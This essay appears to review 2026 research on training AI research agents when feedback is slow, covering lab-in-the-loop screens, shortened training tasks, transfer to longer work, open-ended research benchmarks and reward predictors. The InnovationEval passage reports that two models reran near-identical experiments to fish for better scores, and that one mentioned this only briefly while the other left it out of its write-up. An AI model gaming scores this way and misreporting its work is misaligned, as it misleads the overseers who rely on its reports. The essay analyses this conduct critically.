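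*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) uses short strands of DNA that bind to chosen molecules, because tests on them are fast enough for several rounds and measure both successes and failures. One round showed that many designs also bound to the wrong targets. The agents traced the fault to certain sequence patterns, which they could not have learned from a single pass-or-fail reward, and switched to other structures.

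Training might still help agents more than reading the results alone. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) studied agents that choose which genes to test next in CRISPR screens, experiments that alter many genes to find the few that affect a trait. General language models did worse when they couldn't see the results of earlier rounds, so they were using those results. A policy trained specifically to adapt to experimental results found the relevant genes more effectively than these models.

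Screens of this kind may be the easiest laboratory work to train on. An assay that tests 10,000 designs in a month provides 10,000 rewards, more than the number of experiments in Si and colleagues' pretraining run. But it allows only 12 rounds of updates a year, and the agent mostly learns to design molecules. It learns little about whether the project was worth starting, because all 10,000 designs belong to one project.

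### Experiments that would settle the question

For machine learning, developers could give three copies of one model the same number of experiments. One copy would train on the average reward, another would train on an objective that favours the best results, and the third would search without training. All three should be able to build on earlier solutions. The developers would then repeat each winning experiment to rule out luck, and compare the best ideas on problems that none of the copies had trained on. Doing this with experiments that take 25 minutes, a day and a week would show whether agents still learn well from real results when they get fewer of them.

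A laboratory could run a smaller version with two copies of an agent. Each would propose experiments over five or six monthly rounds and read all its earlier results, but the laboratory would update the parameters of only one. Both copies would get the same number of tests, including repeats to measure noise. If the updated copy found better designs by the last round, and did so again in a second project, that would be good evidence that agents can learn more from slow results by training on them than by only reading them.

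## Whether skill from short tasks carries over to long research

Developers can reward agents based on real results when each experiment takes minutes, but they want to use the agents on projects that take weeks or months. In 2026, four groups trained agents on work that takes between a few seconds and several hours, then tested them on longer or different work. All four agents improved. However, the longest test allowed 12 hours, and the tests were at most about 13 times as long as the training tasks. Going from one-hour tasks to a month-long project would be a 720-fold increase.

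### Shortening the training tasks

Machine-learning engineering is slow mainly because the agent's code has to process large datasets. Zhou and colleagues, at Meta, cut the wait by generating new tasks with very small ones. Their system, SandMLE, starts with a real competition task and extracts its structure, such as the type of data and the number of categories to predict. Language models then invent a new task with that structure. A task about identifying animals in photographs, for example, might become one about rating damage to roads. A program generates the road images and labels each one with a hidden rule,

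*l* = *f*(*z*) + *ε*

where *l* is the severity of the damage, *f*(*z*) depends on some feature of the image, such as the share of its pixels that lie on an edge, and *ε* is noise, such as blur. The agent has to learn the rule from some of the images well enough to label the rest.

Each task has only 50 to 200 examples, compared with 196,157 in one of the original tasks. Running the code once takes under 15 seconds instead of nearly 200. A GRPO update with four attempts of 20 steps therefore needs at most 20 minutes of execution instead of four and a half hours. Taking a small sample of a real competition's data would be simpler, but it would change the test set, so people's scores from the competition would no longer be a fair comparison.

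SandMLE also writes several baseline solutions for each task, from simple to sophisticated, and uses their scores as milestones for the reward. Suppose three baselines reach accuracies of 55%, 70% and 82%, and four attempts by the agent reach 50%, 60%, 74% and 75%. If only beating the best baseline counted, all four attempts would get 0, and the equal rewards would give GRPO no learning signal. With one point for each baseline beaten, they get 0, 1, 2 and 2, and training favours the last two. These milestones measure the quality of the final predictions, so the agent can't earn points for intermediate steps that don't improve them.

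Zhou and colleagues tested three models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, on MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 real competitions, and measured how often an agent's score would have won a medal. Reinforcement learning on the tiny tasks led to a medal rate 20.3% to 66.9% higher than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example solutions. These are relative gains, so a rise from 15% to 25% of competitions would count as 67%. The trained models also did better inside unfamiliar scaffolds (the programs that run a model and connect it to tools), scoring up to 32.4% higher on another set of competitions.

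A program scores the predictions in both training and testing, so the gains can't come from learning what a judge model rates highly. But SandMLE shortened the wait after each step without necessarily reducing the number of steps. Tiny datasets also leave out some decisions that matter with large ones, such as when to try an idea on a sample first or when to stop a slow training run. The agents evidently learned other skills that help in real competitions. Nobody knows how much more they would have learned from full-size tasks, because reinforcement learning on those was too slow to run as a comparison.

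Liu and colleagues trained an agent, KLong, to replicate research papers, which takes it about 12 hours per paper. During reinforcement learning, they gave it the full task but stopped every attempt at a time limit, such as two hours, and had a judge score whatever code existed. They raised the limit in stages. An agent trained this way could learn to produce partial work quickly, because it earns nothing for work that would improve the result only after the limit. Raising the limit should reduce that risk.

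Before this, KLong was trained to imitate thousands of long replication attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These attempts were too long for the model to process at once, so Liu and colleagues split each into overlapping pieces. Every piece began with the instructions and the part where the agent reads the paper, so the model always had the context that explained the later work.

The table gives KLong's scores on PaperBench, where agents try to replicate 20 papers and their code is graded against rubrics written by the papers' authors.

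| Stage of training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| General fine-tuning | 38.63 |
| Imitating long replication attempts | 55.92 |
| Reinforcement learning with rising time limits | 62.59 |

Imitation accounted for 17.29 of the 23.96 points gained (72%) and raised the average length of an attempt from 115 turns to 733. KLong therefore learned to keep working mainly from examples of long work, and training on shortened episodes added a smaller improvement. This is close to Lambert's suggestion of preparing the first long episodes for a model to learn from, except that a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, produced them, which isn't an option for developers of the strongest models. KLong still scored lower than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which scored 69.75.

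Liu and colleagues tested KLong with PaperBench's official judge but trained it with a different judge model, partly to save money and partly to avoid training against the official one. Both judges check code against a rubric, though, and may overlook the same faults. The training was also tailored to PaperBench, but KLong's scores rose on four other sets of tasks, including software repair and machine-learning competitions.

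### Carrying skill into new subjects

Falck and colleagues trained Faraday on 242 tasks. In each task, the agent gets a machine-learning paper with one results figure removed and has to reproduce that figure. Many of the original experiments needed far more computing than Faraday's limit of an hour on a seventh of a chip, so the agent often has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the paper's claim. It can delegate the programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs a much larger model. A judge then scores the result on how well the figure matches, whether the work supports the claim, whether the experiment follows the paper's method, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether it cheated.

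The test set has 68 tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences. Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of them, compared with 73% of the training tasks. If the three agents were equally good, each would come first about a third of the time. Faraday's average score was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. Falck and colleagues report that its lead was especially large in structural biology and materials science.

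One of the test papers shows that models predict the forces between atoms better when they train on more data. Faraday repeated the experiment five times at each amount of data and reported how much the results varied. In its best attempt, GPT-5.5 ran each experiment once. Habits like repeating experiments should also be useful in longer projects. They seem hard to instil with instructions, because 24 rounds of automatic rewriting barely improved GPT-5.5's prompt.

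The evidence has two weaknesses. The judge that scored the test also supplied Faraday's training rewards, and its scores only partly match those of human experts. Some of Faraday's lead may therefore come from learning what this judge scores highly, which Claude and GPT-5.5 had no chance to learn. The test tasks also had the same format and one-hour limit as the training tasks. Falck and colleagues tested slightly more original work by changing the dataset or the claim in 20 tasks. Faraday beat GPT-5.5 on 19 of them, but nobody checked whether the judge's scores are reliable for invented experiments.

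*AREX-2* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer between more distant subjects. The team, at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, trained a model with 27 billion parameters to imitate a teacher agent, without reinforcement learning. The teacher worked on machine-learning and programming tasks for hours at a time, making hundreds of tool calls, and a program scored each solution it submitted. The team kept an episode if its best score was high enough, even if many of the attempts in it had failed.

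The model did not learn to imitate the failures. If the teacher's third attempt broke the program and its fourth found the bug, AREX-2 read the third attempt but learned to predict only the diagnosis and repair. Qian and colleagues wanted to teach two abilities, which they express as

total improvement ≈ *r̄* × *T**

where *r̄* is the average gain from a productive round of work and *T** is the number of rounds before the agent stops making progress. An agent that gains 2 points a round for 10 rounds improves as much as one that gains 1 point for 20. Their hypothesis is that both abilities are general, so that an agent can learn them in programming, where scoring is easy, and use them elsewhere.

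They tested this on web research, without adding new training examples for it. AREX-2 did better on all four sets of questions than their earlier models, which had trained on the same web-research data. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, AREX-2 got 84.0% right and the best earlier model got 82.5%. When both models had about 140 turns per question, AREX-2 led by more than 12 points. But the earlier models had 4 billion and 122 billion parameters, so AREX-2 must have started from a different base model. Without that base model's own scores on these questions, we can't easily tell how much of the gain came from practice at programming.

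Qian and colleagues did test the base model on machine-learning competitions. They also varied the number of rounds and gave some versions "skills", short documents of advice about machine-learning methods or the kind of task at hand.

| Model | Skill documents | Rounds | Competitions with a medal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | None | Standard | 28.8% |
| Base model | General | Standard | 41.2% |
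| Base model | General and task-specific | More | 68.2% |
| AREX-2 | General and task-specific | Standard | 75.8% |
| AREX-2 | General and task-specific | More | 81.8% |

Documents and extra rounds raised the base model's score by 39.4 points without any training. Training then added 13.6 points, or about three of the 22 competitions. This fits the view that much of what agents lack on long tasks is practical knowledge, some of which developers can supply in writing.

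### Carrying skill into longer tasks

The table compares the length of the training tasks with the length of the tests. Qian and colleagues say only that the AREX-2 episodes took hours, so the three hours in its row is an assumption.

| Agent and test | Training length | Test length | Test length ÷ training length | Scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SandMLE, real competitions | Under 15 seconds per run of the code | Nearly 200 seconds | At least 13 | Programs in both |
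| KLong, PaperBench | 2-hour limit for reinforcement learning | About 12 hours | 6 | Different judges, similar rubrics |
| Faraday, other sciences | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 | Same judge in both |
| Faraday, full-size experiments | 1 hour | Up to 8 hours | Up to 8 | Same judge in both |
| AREX-2, programming and competitions | About 3 hours (assumed) | 5 and 12 hours | 1.7 and 4 | Programs in both |

KLong's ratio of 6 overstates how far its skill had to carry over to longer tasks, because the attempts it imitated were much longer than two hours. AREX-2 also learned from long episodes. Both results are better evidence that long examples help with long tasks than that short examples are enough.

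Faraday's full-size trial is the most direct test of transfer to longer work. Falck and colleagues chose one figure from each of eight papers outside the training set and gave Faraday and Claude Opus 4.8 enough resources to repeat the original experiments at full size. They allowed up to eight hours and eight B300 chips, at least 56 times as many chips as in training. Faraday scored higher on average and on five of the eight papers.

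That is encouraging but weak evidence. Each agent tried each task once, and if the two were evenly matched, a given one would still win at least five times out of eight 36% of the time. Reliably telling a true win rate of 60% from an even match would take about 200 tasks. Falck and colleagues had also not checked the judge against human ratings on experiments this large. They stopped at eight hours because a longer episode would not fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Even an eightfold increase is only three doublings, and getting from an hour to a month takes nine and a half.

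On 188 difficult programming problems, AREX-2's average score was 54.4 after one hour, 65.9 after two and 70.7 after five. It was still improving in the fifth hour, when it gained 2.2 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, stopped improving at 44.7 after two hours. AREX-2 appears to make better use of a long session, but its developers had optimised the software around it, which may explain part of the difference.

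A small controlled experiment had a much less encouraging result. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters that learned by imitation to complete four-step workflows perfectly. The same model completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and none with sixteen steps. Models trained directly on the longer workflows learned them.

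The researchers also gave the four-step model a correct history at each step and checked whether it chose the right next action. Beyond the fourth step, it chose correctly 68.8% of the time in eight-step workflows and 50.4% of the time in sixteen-step ones. At 68.8% accuracy per step, the model would get four steps in a row right 22% of the time, close to the 25% observed, and at 50.4% it would almost never get twelve in a row right.

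Here, accuracy per step fell sharply as soon as the workflow went past the length used in training. This matters for the argument that developers can enable agents to complete longer tasks by making them more reliable on short ones, because the calculation behind it assumes that accuracy per step stays the same as tasks get longer. However, longer workflows also gave the model more intermediate material to keep track of, so the number of steps may not have caused the drop. The model was also tiny by current standards, and a large one that has already seen many kinds of long work in pretraining might lose much less accuracy.

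The length of training episodes can also affect how persistent an agent is. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares command-line agents trained on episodes of different lengths, labelled 4K to 16K (presumably thousands of tokens). The 4K agent tended to give up too early, which supports the worry that agents trained on short tasks will abandon slow projects. The 16K agent was the most persistent at recovering from setbacks, but it often kept going when it should have stopped. For instance, on a web-scraping task it would write a working script, notice a small formatting problem and break the script while fixing it.

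On a text-editing task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13 steps on average. The 16K agent succeeded in three of eight and took 23. A difference of two attempts could easily be luck, but it fits the pattern in the failed runs. An agent that has practised only on long projects may therefore also need short ones to learn when a job is finished.

### Results on open-ended research

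In all these tests, someone had already defined the goal, and usually someone had already reached it. Agents have had more trouble when they had to find something new.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, from October 2026, tests whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), further trains a language model by having it teach itself from its own mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen SDPO. Epoch AI gave each 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

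Sol's figure would be 35% on a generous reading (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). But Sol's method made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied the useful part from earlier work.

Both models also reran almost identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

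Newer models had an easier version of the task because they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original. Owen and Bye take this to mean that carrying out ideas, not just having them, is still a bottleneck.

In July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could answer the central questions of two unpublished research papers, given six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The papers' original authors graded the work and rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article about the same two cases, contrasts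 these results with the many recent tests in which agents made progress on narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

*FrontierML*, a November benchmark from Radar Digital, reported a similar outcome. Five models fell below the target on 25 machine-learning research challenges. The models had 12 hours and access to H100 chips, and had to devise their own experiments and measures of success.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. Each of its eight tasks sets a research problem and allows 40 H100-hours of experiments or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever runs out first. A separate coding agent writes and runs the experiments, so that programming skill does not affect the comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each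 task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it could reach a human expert's score with less than half the experimental computing. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as an average human attempt.

Models are also improving quickly on tasks with clear goals. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had access to the company's internal data and thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI's help with the research.

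### Why slow feedback may not be the cause

These tests did not vary the speed of feedback while keeping everything else the same. Their results could mean that models do well when feedback is fast and badly when it is slow, but there are several other possible explanations.

| Test | Time or computing allowed | How success was measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TasteVal | 40 H100-hours or 120 hours | Score on a fixed problem | Best model beat the experts |
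| InnovationEval | 3,000 GPU-hours | Improvement over an existing method | 15% of the human gain for Sol, none for Fable 5 |
| Two unpublished papers | 6 days | Verdict of the original authors | Both rejected |

The 120 hours in TasteVal are close to the six days (144 hours) that Kirgis and colleagues allowed. Models beat experts in TasteVal but failed in the other test, so project length alone can't explain the difference. Ambiguity might explain it, because TasteVal agents had a score to improve, while the other agents had to decide what would count as a convincing answer. But TasteVal also came out three months later, and Opus 5.5 may be a better researcher than the earlier models.

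Ambiguity can't fully explain the models' poor results either, because they also did badly on InnovationEval, which had clear measures of success. InnovationEval required a new method that could compete with published research, which may be harder than choosing good experiments for a given problem. Since Astra and Fable 5.1 struggled even when they knew the method, part of the problem was implementation, a skill developers can train models in with fast feedback.

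In all three tests, agents could see experimental results as they worked. If slow feedback limited their performance, it must have done so before the tests, by discouraging developers from training them on similar projects. The developers don't publish how long their training tasks are, so outsiders can't compare models trained on long projects with models that weren't.

Such projects are also expensive and hard to grade, and either reason could have kept developers from using them. If every experiment in the two unpublished papers finished instantly, developers could run far more training episodes, but they would still need a way to tell a convincing answer from a poor one. The same grading problem appeared in the InnovationEval reruns, where models used the score available after every run to make useless methods look good. Faster feedback would have let them do this more often.

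METR's finding is ambiguous in the same way. A well-specified task usually has a quick check, a clear goal and many similar problems to practise on, and any of these could explain the faster progress. The samples are also small, with one human method in InnovationEval and two papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. These results show that the abilities agents learn are not yet enough for reliable open-ended research, but not that longer training tasks would fix that.

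### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would separate the effect of the number of decisions in a project from the effect of waiting for results. Developers could do this cheaply by running several thousand machine-learning experiments in advance and storing the results. When an agent requested an experiment, the software would look up the result and release it either at once or after a simulated month. A simulated three-month project would take perhaps an hour. With a one-month wait, the agent would see only three batches of results, so it would face the same planning problem as in a slow laboratory.

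Four copies of one model would train on different versions of these projects.

| Copy | Decisions per project | Results arrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | At once |
| B | 10 | After a simulated month |
| C | 100 | At once |
| D | 100 | After a simulated month |

The developers would then test all four, and an untrained copy, on new projects with 100 decisions and month-long waits. If A did as well as D, training on short tasks with fast feedback would be enough, at least for projects of this kind. If C matched D but A and B fell behind, agents would need practice with many decisions but not with waiting. If B matched D but A and C fell behind, they would need practice with waiting but not with many decisions. If D beat all the others, they would need both.

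Each copy should make the same total number of decisions in training, so A and B would complete ten times as many projects as C and D. The final score should come from the stored results, not from a judge that any copy had trained with. The test would need about 200 projects to detect a win rate of 60%. To measure the effect of ambiguity, the developers could repeat the training with expert grades instead of the stored scores as the reward.

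Stored results cover only experiments that someone thought of in advance, so this test would not measure the ability to invent something new. Copies A and D should also attempt a few dozen real projects, each lasting several weeks. Researchers would grade the results without knowing which copy produced them. The projects could run in parallel, and the agents would not need to train on them, so this part would take weeks instead of years.

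## Whether a model can predict how an experiment will turn out

If a model could predict experimental results accurately enough, developers could use its predictions as rewards and train a research agent without waiting for most of the agent's experiments to finish. The model can learn to predict results from past research. A clinical trial that ended in 2020 may have taken four years, but developers can use its result as a training example immediately.

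The best predictors now pick the better of two machine-learning ideas or programs in roughly 65% to 80% of cases. One group has trained agents mostly on predicted scores, with no loss of performance. But its real experiments took at most 20 minutes each, so the group could correct the predictor throughout training.

### Learning from finished experiments

To make a training example, developers take a paper that compares two methods, describe each method without its results, and ask the predictor which did better. Wen, Si and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such examples from conference papers (*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, 2025). The correct answer was the method that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks.

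A language model may already have read the paper that reports an experiment, or a later one that mentions it, and remember which option did better. Researchers call this *leakage*. A predictor that relies on memory does well on old experiments but fails on new ones, and an agent needs predictions only for new ones.

One way to avoid testing a model on results it has already seen is to use ideas published after its *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training text ends. In every test pair that Wen and colleagues used, at least one idea came out after 1 June 2024, GPT-4.1's cutoff. The predictor could look up related papers, but only those from before that date. A method may still circulate before its official publication, so unpublished ideas are a safer test. Wen and colleagues obtained 35 from an earlier study, about half written by a language model and half by experts. None had appeared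 online, and researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. Pairing the ideas with their baselines and removing ties left 33 pairs.

| Test | Pairs | Trained GPT-4.1 | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published ideas from several areas of AI | 1,585 | 77.0% | 51.9% before training |
| Published ideas about language models | 45 | 64.4% | 48.9% for experts |
| Unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | None |

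The model was right on 21 of 33 unpublished ideas, and a coin flip would do at least that well 8% of the time. Always choosing the baseline might also beat 50% if most of the new ideas failed. The model beat the experts by only seven pairs out of 45. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and the majority's choice counted as the experts' answer. The best expert on each topic, picked after the answers were known, scored 60.0%.

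The published record also omits most failures. Papers usually report that their own method beat older ones, so a predictor could do well by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that their predictor was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had, which suggests that it did not rely on this shortcut. They also had a language model propose hundreds of other shortcuts, such as favouring more specialised ideas. Across the 289 they tested, accuracy averaged 81.3% when the shortcut favoured the winner and 68.5% when it favoured the loser. The predictor therefore relies partly on such features but still does well when they favour the wrong idea.

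*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) showed that a much smaller model can learn the task. The researchers collected 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It got 77.1% of the test pairs right, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

Language models often favour whichever idea comes first, so both groups asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times. A model that guesses at random each time would score 25% on average, while one that ignores the order but can't tell which idea is better would score 50%. A score between 25% and 50% may therefore reflect consistency rather than skill at prediction.

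Mule and colleagues did not split their main test by date. The test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, so Qwen3-8B might have read about some of them. On 705 pairs from fields other than language processing, with results reported in 2024 or later, the same model scored 45.7%, the best variant 49.1% and GPT-5 46.0%. The drop could come from the change of field, less leakage, or both. Mule and colleagues' best variant scored 67.5% on the test pairs of Wen and colleagues, so some of the skill carries over.

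That variant often gave "more recent" as a reason for choosing an idea, although the descriptions contained no dates. Favoring newer methods is sensible on leaderboards, where they often win, but it would be useless for judging an agent's proposals, which are all equally new.

### Reading a plan or running a pilot

A predictor can also use results from a small version of the experiment. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches with language models, without training them further. The models received two candidate programs from an earlier run of a research agent, along with programs the agent had already tried and their scores. They then predicted which candidate would lead to the better result, counting later improvements to it.

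| Evidence available | Correct choices |
| --- | --- |
| Plans, code and earlier scores, one model | 65–67% |
| The same, with three models combined | 69% |
| Pilot experiments of up to 5 minutes | 79% |
| Pilot experiments of up to 30 minutes | 83% |
| Pilot experiments of up to 4 hours | 84% |

Five minutes of real evidence helped more than combining three of the strongest models, and the next four hours added only about five points. Pilots worked better with the full dataset than with a sample. They led to wrong predictions more often when they left out the learning-rate schedule. A pilot that omits something the full experiment depends on can make the wrong idea look better.

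Foster and colleagues then had an agent generate 15 candidates at each step and run only the one the predictor selected. On 20 research tasks, scored so that 1 matches the best published result, this raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711 without pilots and to 0.729 with them. Running all 15 and keeping the best would have given 0.748. Both versions took about 15 hours to reach the score the ordinary agent had after 24.

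Pilots reduce the delay in slow research but don't remove it. A five-minute pilot can expose a bug in a training program, but some experiments have no useful small version, such as a test of whether a drug still works after a year.

### Which experiments are predictable

Two studies from October 2026 compared predictions across different kinds of experiment. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, which had used about 172,000 H100-hours in total. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each change would improve a reference program, with and without records of earlier experiments on the same program. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and real improvements, which is 1 if the order is exactly right and 0 if there is no relationship. The computing column gives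 each project's average per experiment.

| What the experiments tried to improve | H100-hours per experiment | Records shown | Correlation without records | Correlation with records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining of a small language model | 18 | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Pretraining of a diffusion language model | 72 | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Teaching mathematics to a small model using a larger one | 37 | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
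| Reinforcement learning for programming | 407 | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Speed of a finished model | 16 | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

Records helped in every case, and far more than extra reasoning did. In the first row's project, increasing Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89.

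When Opus 5 had records to draw on, reinforcement learning experiments were the hardest for it to predict, but it had only 34 records of them, and they were the most expensive experiments. We can't tell whether reinforcement learning is inherently less predictable or Opus 5 had too few examples. Slow research is also likely to have too few examples, since a field whose experiments take months accumulates results slowly.

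Records from related projects can partly fill the gap. Across five pretraining projects, adding records from the other four raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. But similar changes can have opposite effects in different settings. In one case, a simple statistical method predicted that a change involving Muon, an optimizer, would improve the error measure by 0.018, because such changes had usually helped elsewhere. The target program already used Muon, and the change made the error 0.036 worse. Even without records, Opus 5 predicted that the error would get worse by 0.035.

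In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions, half intended to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new scores without being given any earlier records, and 269 of the changes had usable results. The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in outcomes (*R*² = 0.49). GPT-6 Astra got the direction right 76% of the time, with an *R*² of 0.38.

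Every model underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. This need not affect the ranking of ideas, but an agent trained on such predictions would get too little extra reward for a breakthrough. If predictions and outcomes follow a bell curve, choosing the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest from a large set would yield about √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the best idea.

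Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an *R*² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but only 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, and it did worst on the two image tasks. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea once and stopped every run after 15 minutes, so some of the unexplained variation may be noise that nobody could predict. The competitions are old and public, so the models may have learned from published solutions which techniques tend to work, and that knowledge would help less in a new field.

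Across these studies, the easiest experiments to predict have large effects and resemble many earlier ones. Mule and colleagues' model was right on 71% of close pairs of ideas and about 85% of pairs that were further apart. This is a problem for research agents, because valuable ideas often differ from earlier ones, and an agent that has already found the obvious improvements will mostly be comparing small ones. All of the studies concern machine learning, so they are weak evidence of how well a model could predict a laboratory experiment.

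### Training an agent on predicted scores

Using a predictor to choose which experiment to run is fairly safe, because running the experiment will show if the prediction was wrong. Using it to train a policy is riskier, because the policy learns from predictions that nobody checks. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of training with a method called World Model RL, which uses predicted scores for most attempts and real scores for the rest.

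Their agents write programs for machine-learning competitions. Many attempts can share the chips that generate text, but each finished program needs its own sandbox and its own chip to run. The researchers therefore asked an unchanged copy of the agent's starting model to read each program and predict what would happen if it ran. They describe the predicted score as

predicted score = true score + bias + noise

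Bias is the part of the error that would remain after averaging many of the model's predictions of the same program's score, and noise is the part that would cancel out. The invented example below shows their effects on four solutions, A to D. Like Yang and colleagues' analysis, it calculates advantages without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Case | Scores of A, B, C, D | Advantages of A, B, C, D |
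| --- | --- | --- |
| True scores | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | −0.30, −0.10, +0.10, +0.30 |
| The same bias for all | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | −0.30, −0.10, +0.10, +0.30 |
| Bias that squeezes high scores together | 0.50, 0.70, 0.75, 0.77 | −0.18, +0.02, +0.07, +0.09 |
| Bias in favour of B's style | 0.20, 0.90, 0.60, 0.80 | −0.43, +0.28, −0.03, +0.18 |
| Noise | 0.45, 0.25, 0.55, 0.75 | −0.05, −0.25, +0.05, +0.25 |

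A bias that is the same for every solution does no harm, because subtracting the average removes it. Noise can change which solution ranks higher in one group, but the errors differ between groups and tend to cancel over many updates. A bias in favour of one style of solution is dangerous. If the predictor always overrates elaborate combinations of many models, each update makes that style more common, so more training makes the problem worse.

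Yang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far an agent trained only on predictions can fall short of the best possible average score. After *T* updates, the expected shortfall is at most

(1 − *γμ*/4)^*T* × Δ₀ + (32*M*²/*μ*) × *B*² + (4*Lγ*/*μ*) × *V*

Δ₀ is the shortfall at the start, *γ* is the size of each update, *B* is the largest bias, and *V* is the variance of an update, which increases with the predictor's noise. *L*, *M* and *μ* are constants that depend on the task and the policy. If *γμ*/4 is 0.01, the first term falls to 37% of its starting value after 100 updates and to less than 1% after 500. Smaller updates reduce the third term. The middle term doesn't contain *T* or *γ*, so longer training and smaller updates can't reduce it.

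This is a limit on the worst case, and real agents may do much better. The proof also assumes that the policy can always improve by small steps until it reaches the best possible score, which is not generally true of language models.

### Correcting the predictor with a few real results

To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues ran the programs in about 10% of the groups, so they had both a predicted score and a true one for each of those programs. They fitted a correction to these pairs using isotonic regression, which never reverses the order of two predictions. In the example with squeezed scores, the correction would turn 0.50 into 0.20, 0.70 into 0.40, 0.75 into 0.60 and 0.77 into 0.80, which recovers the true advantages.

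The correction can't remove the bias in favour of B's style, because the predictor gave B 0.90 and D 0.80, and the correction can't put B below D. The closest fit that keeps this order gives A 0.20 and the other three 0.60. B's advantage falls from +0.28 to +0.10, but its true advantage is −0.10, so training still reinforces B. Yang and colleagues prove that the bias term shrinks with training, but they assume that the bias depends only on a solution's true score, so the proof doesn't cover this case. Under that assumption, the term is divided by roughly 1 + *T*/*T*₀ after *T* updates, where *T*₀ depends on how quickly real results arrive. If *T*₀ were 50 updates, the term would halve after 50 updates and fall to a tenth after 450.

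Executed groups get more weight than predicted ones, to reduce the effect of noise. The weight is 1 plus the ratio of the current squared prediction error to its value at the end of a warm-up period, so it starts at 2 and rises if the predictor gets worse.

Yang and colleagues expect training to fall back on real results when the predictor is poor, but they cap the weight on those results at 4. With one executed group and seven predicted ones, the executed group has 4/11 of the influence, or 36%, and the predictions have the other 64% however inaccurate they are.

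Two agents, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, were trained on 45 competitions and tested on 14 others. The scores are average percentiles on the competitions' human leaderboards.

| Reward used in training | GPU-hours (4B) | Score (4B) | GPU-hours (9B) | Score (9B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0 | 7.3 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Real results only | 883 | 15.2 | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| Predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 330 | 16.1 |
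| Predictions with real checks and both corrections | 286 | 16.4 | 349 | 21.6 |

World Model RL used 3.1 to 3.4 times less computing than training on real results and scored slightly higher. Training on predictions alone produced about 70% of the gain from training on real results, even though the predictor was no more capable than the untrained agent. Mixing in real results without the corrections gave 13.5 and 16.8, so the corrections accounted for most of the remaining gain. Agents trained with World Model RL also did better than those trained on real results on a separate set of 60 data-science tasks.

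The theory doesn't explain why training mostly on predicted rewards would work better than training on real rewards, which have no prediction error. Part of the difference may be chance, since there were only 14 test competitions. It is safer to conclude that the agents performed no worse when trained mainly on predictions.

### Predicting the winner instead of the score

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent choosing between two programs needs to know only which will do better. It uses the term World Reward Model for a model that makes this choice directly.

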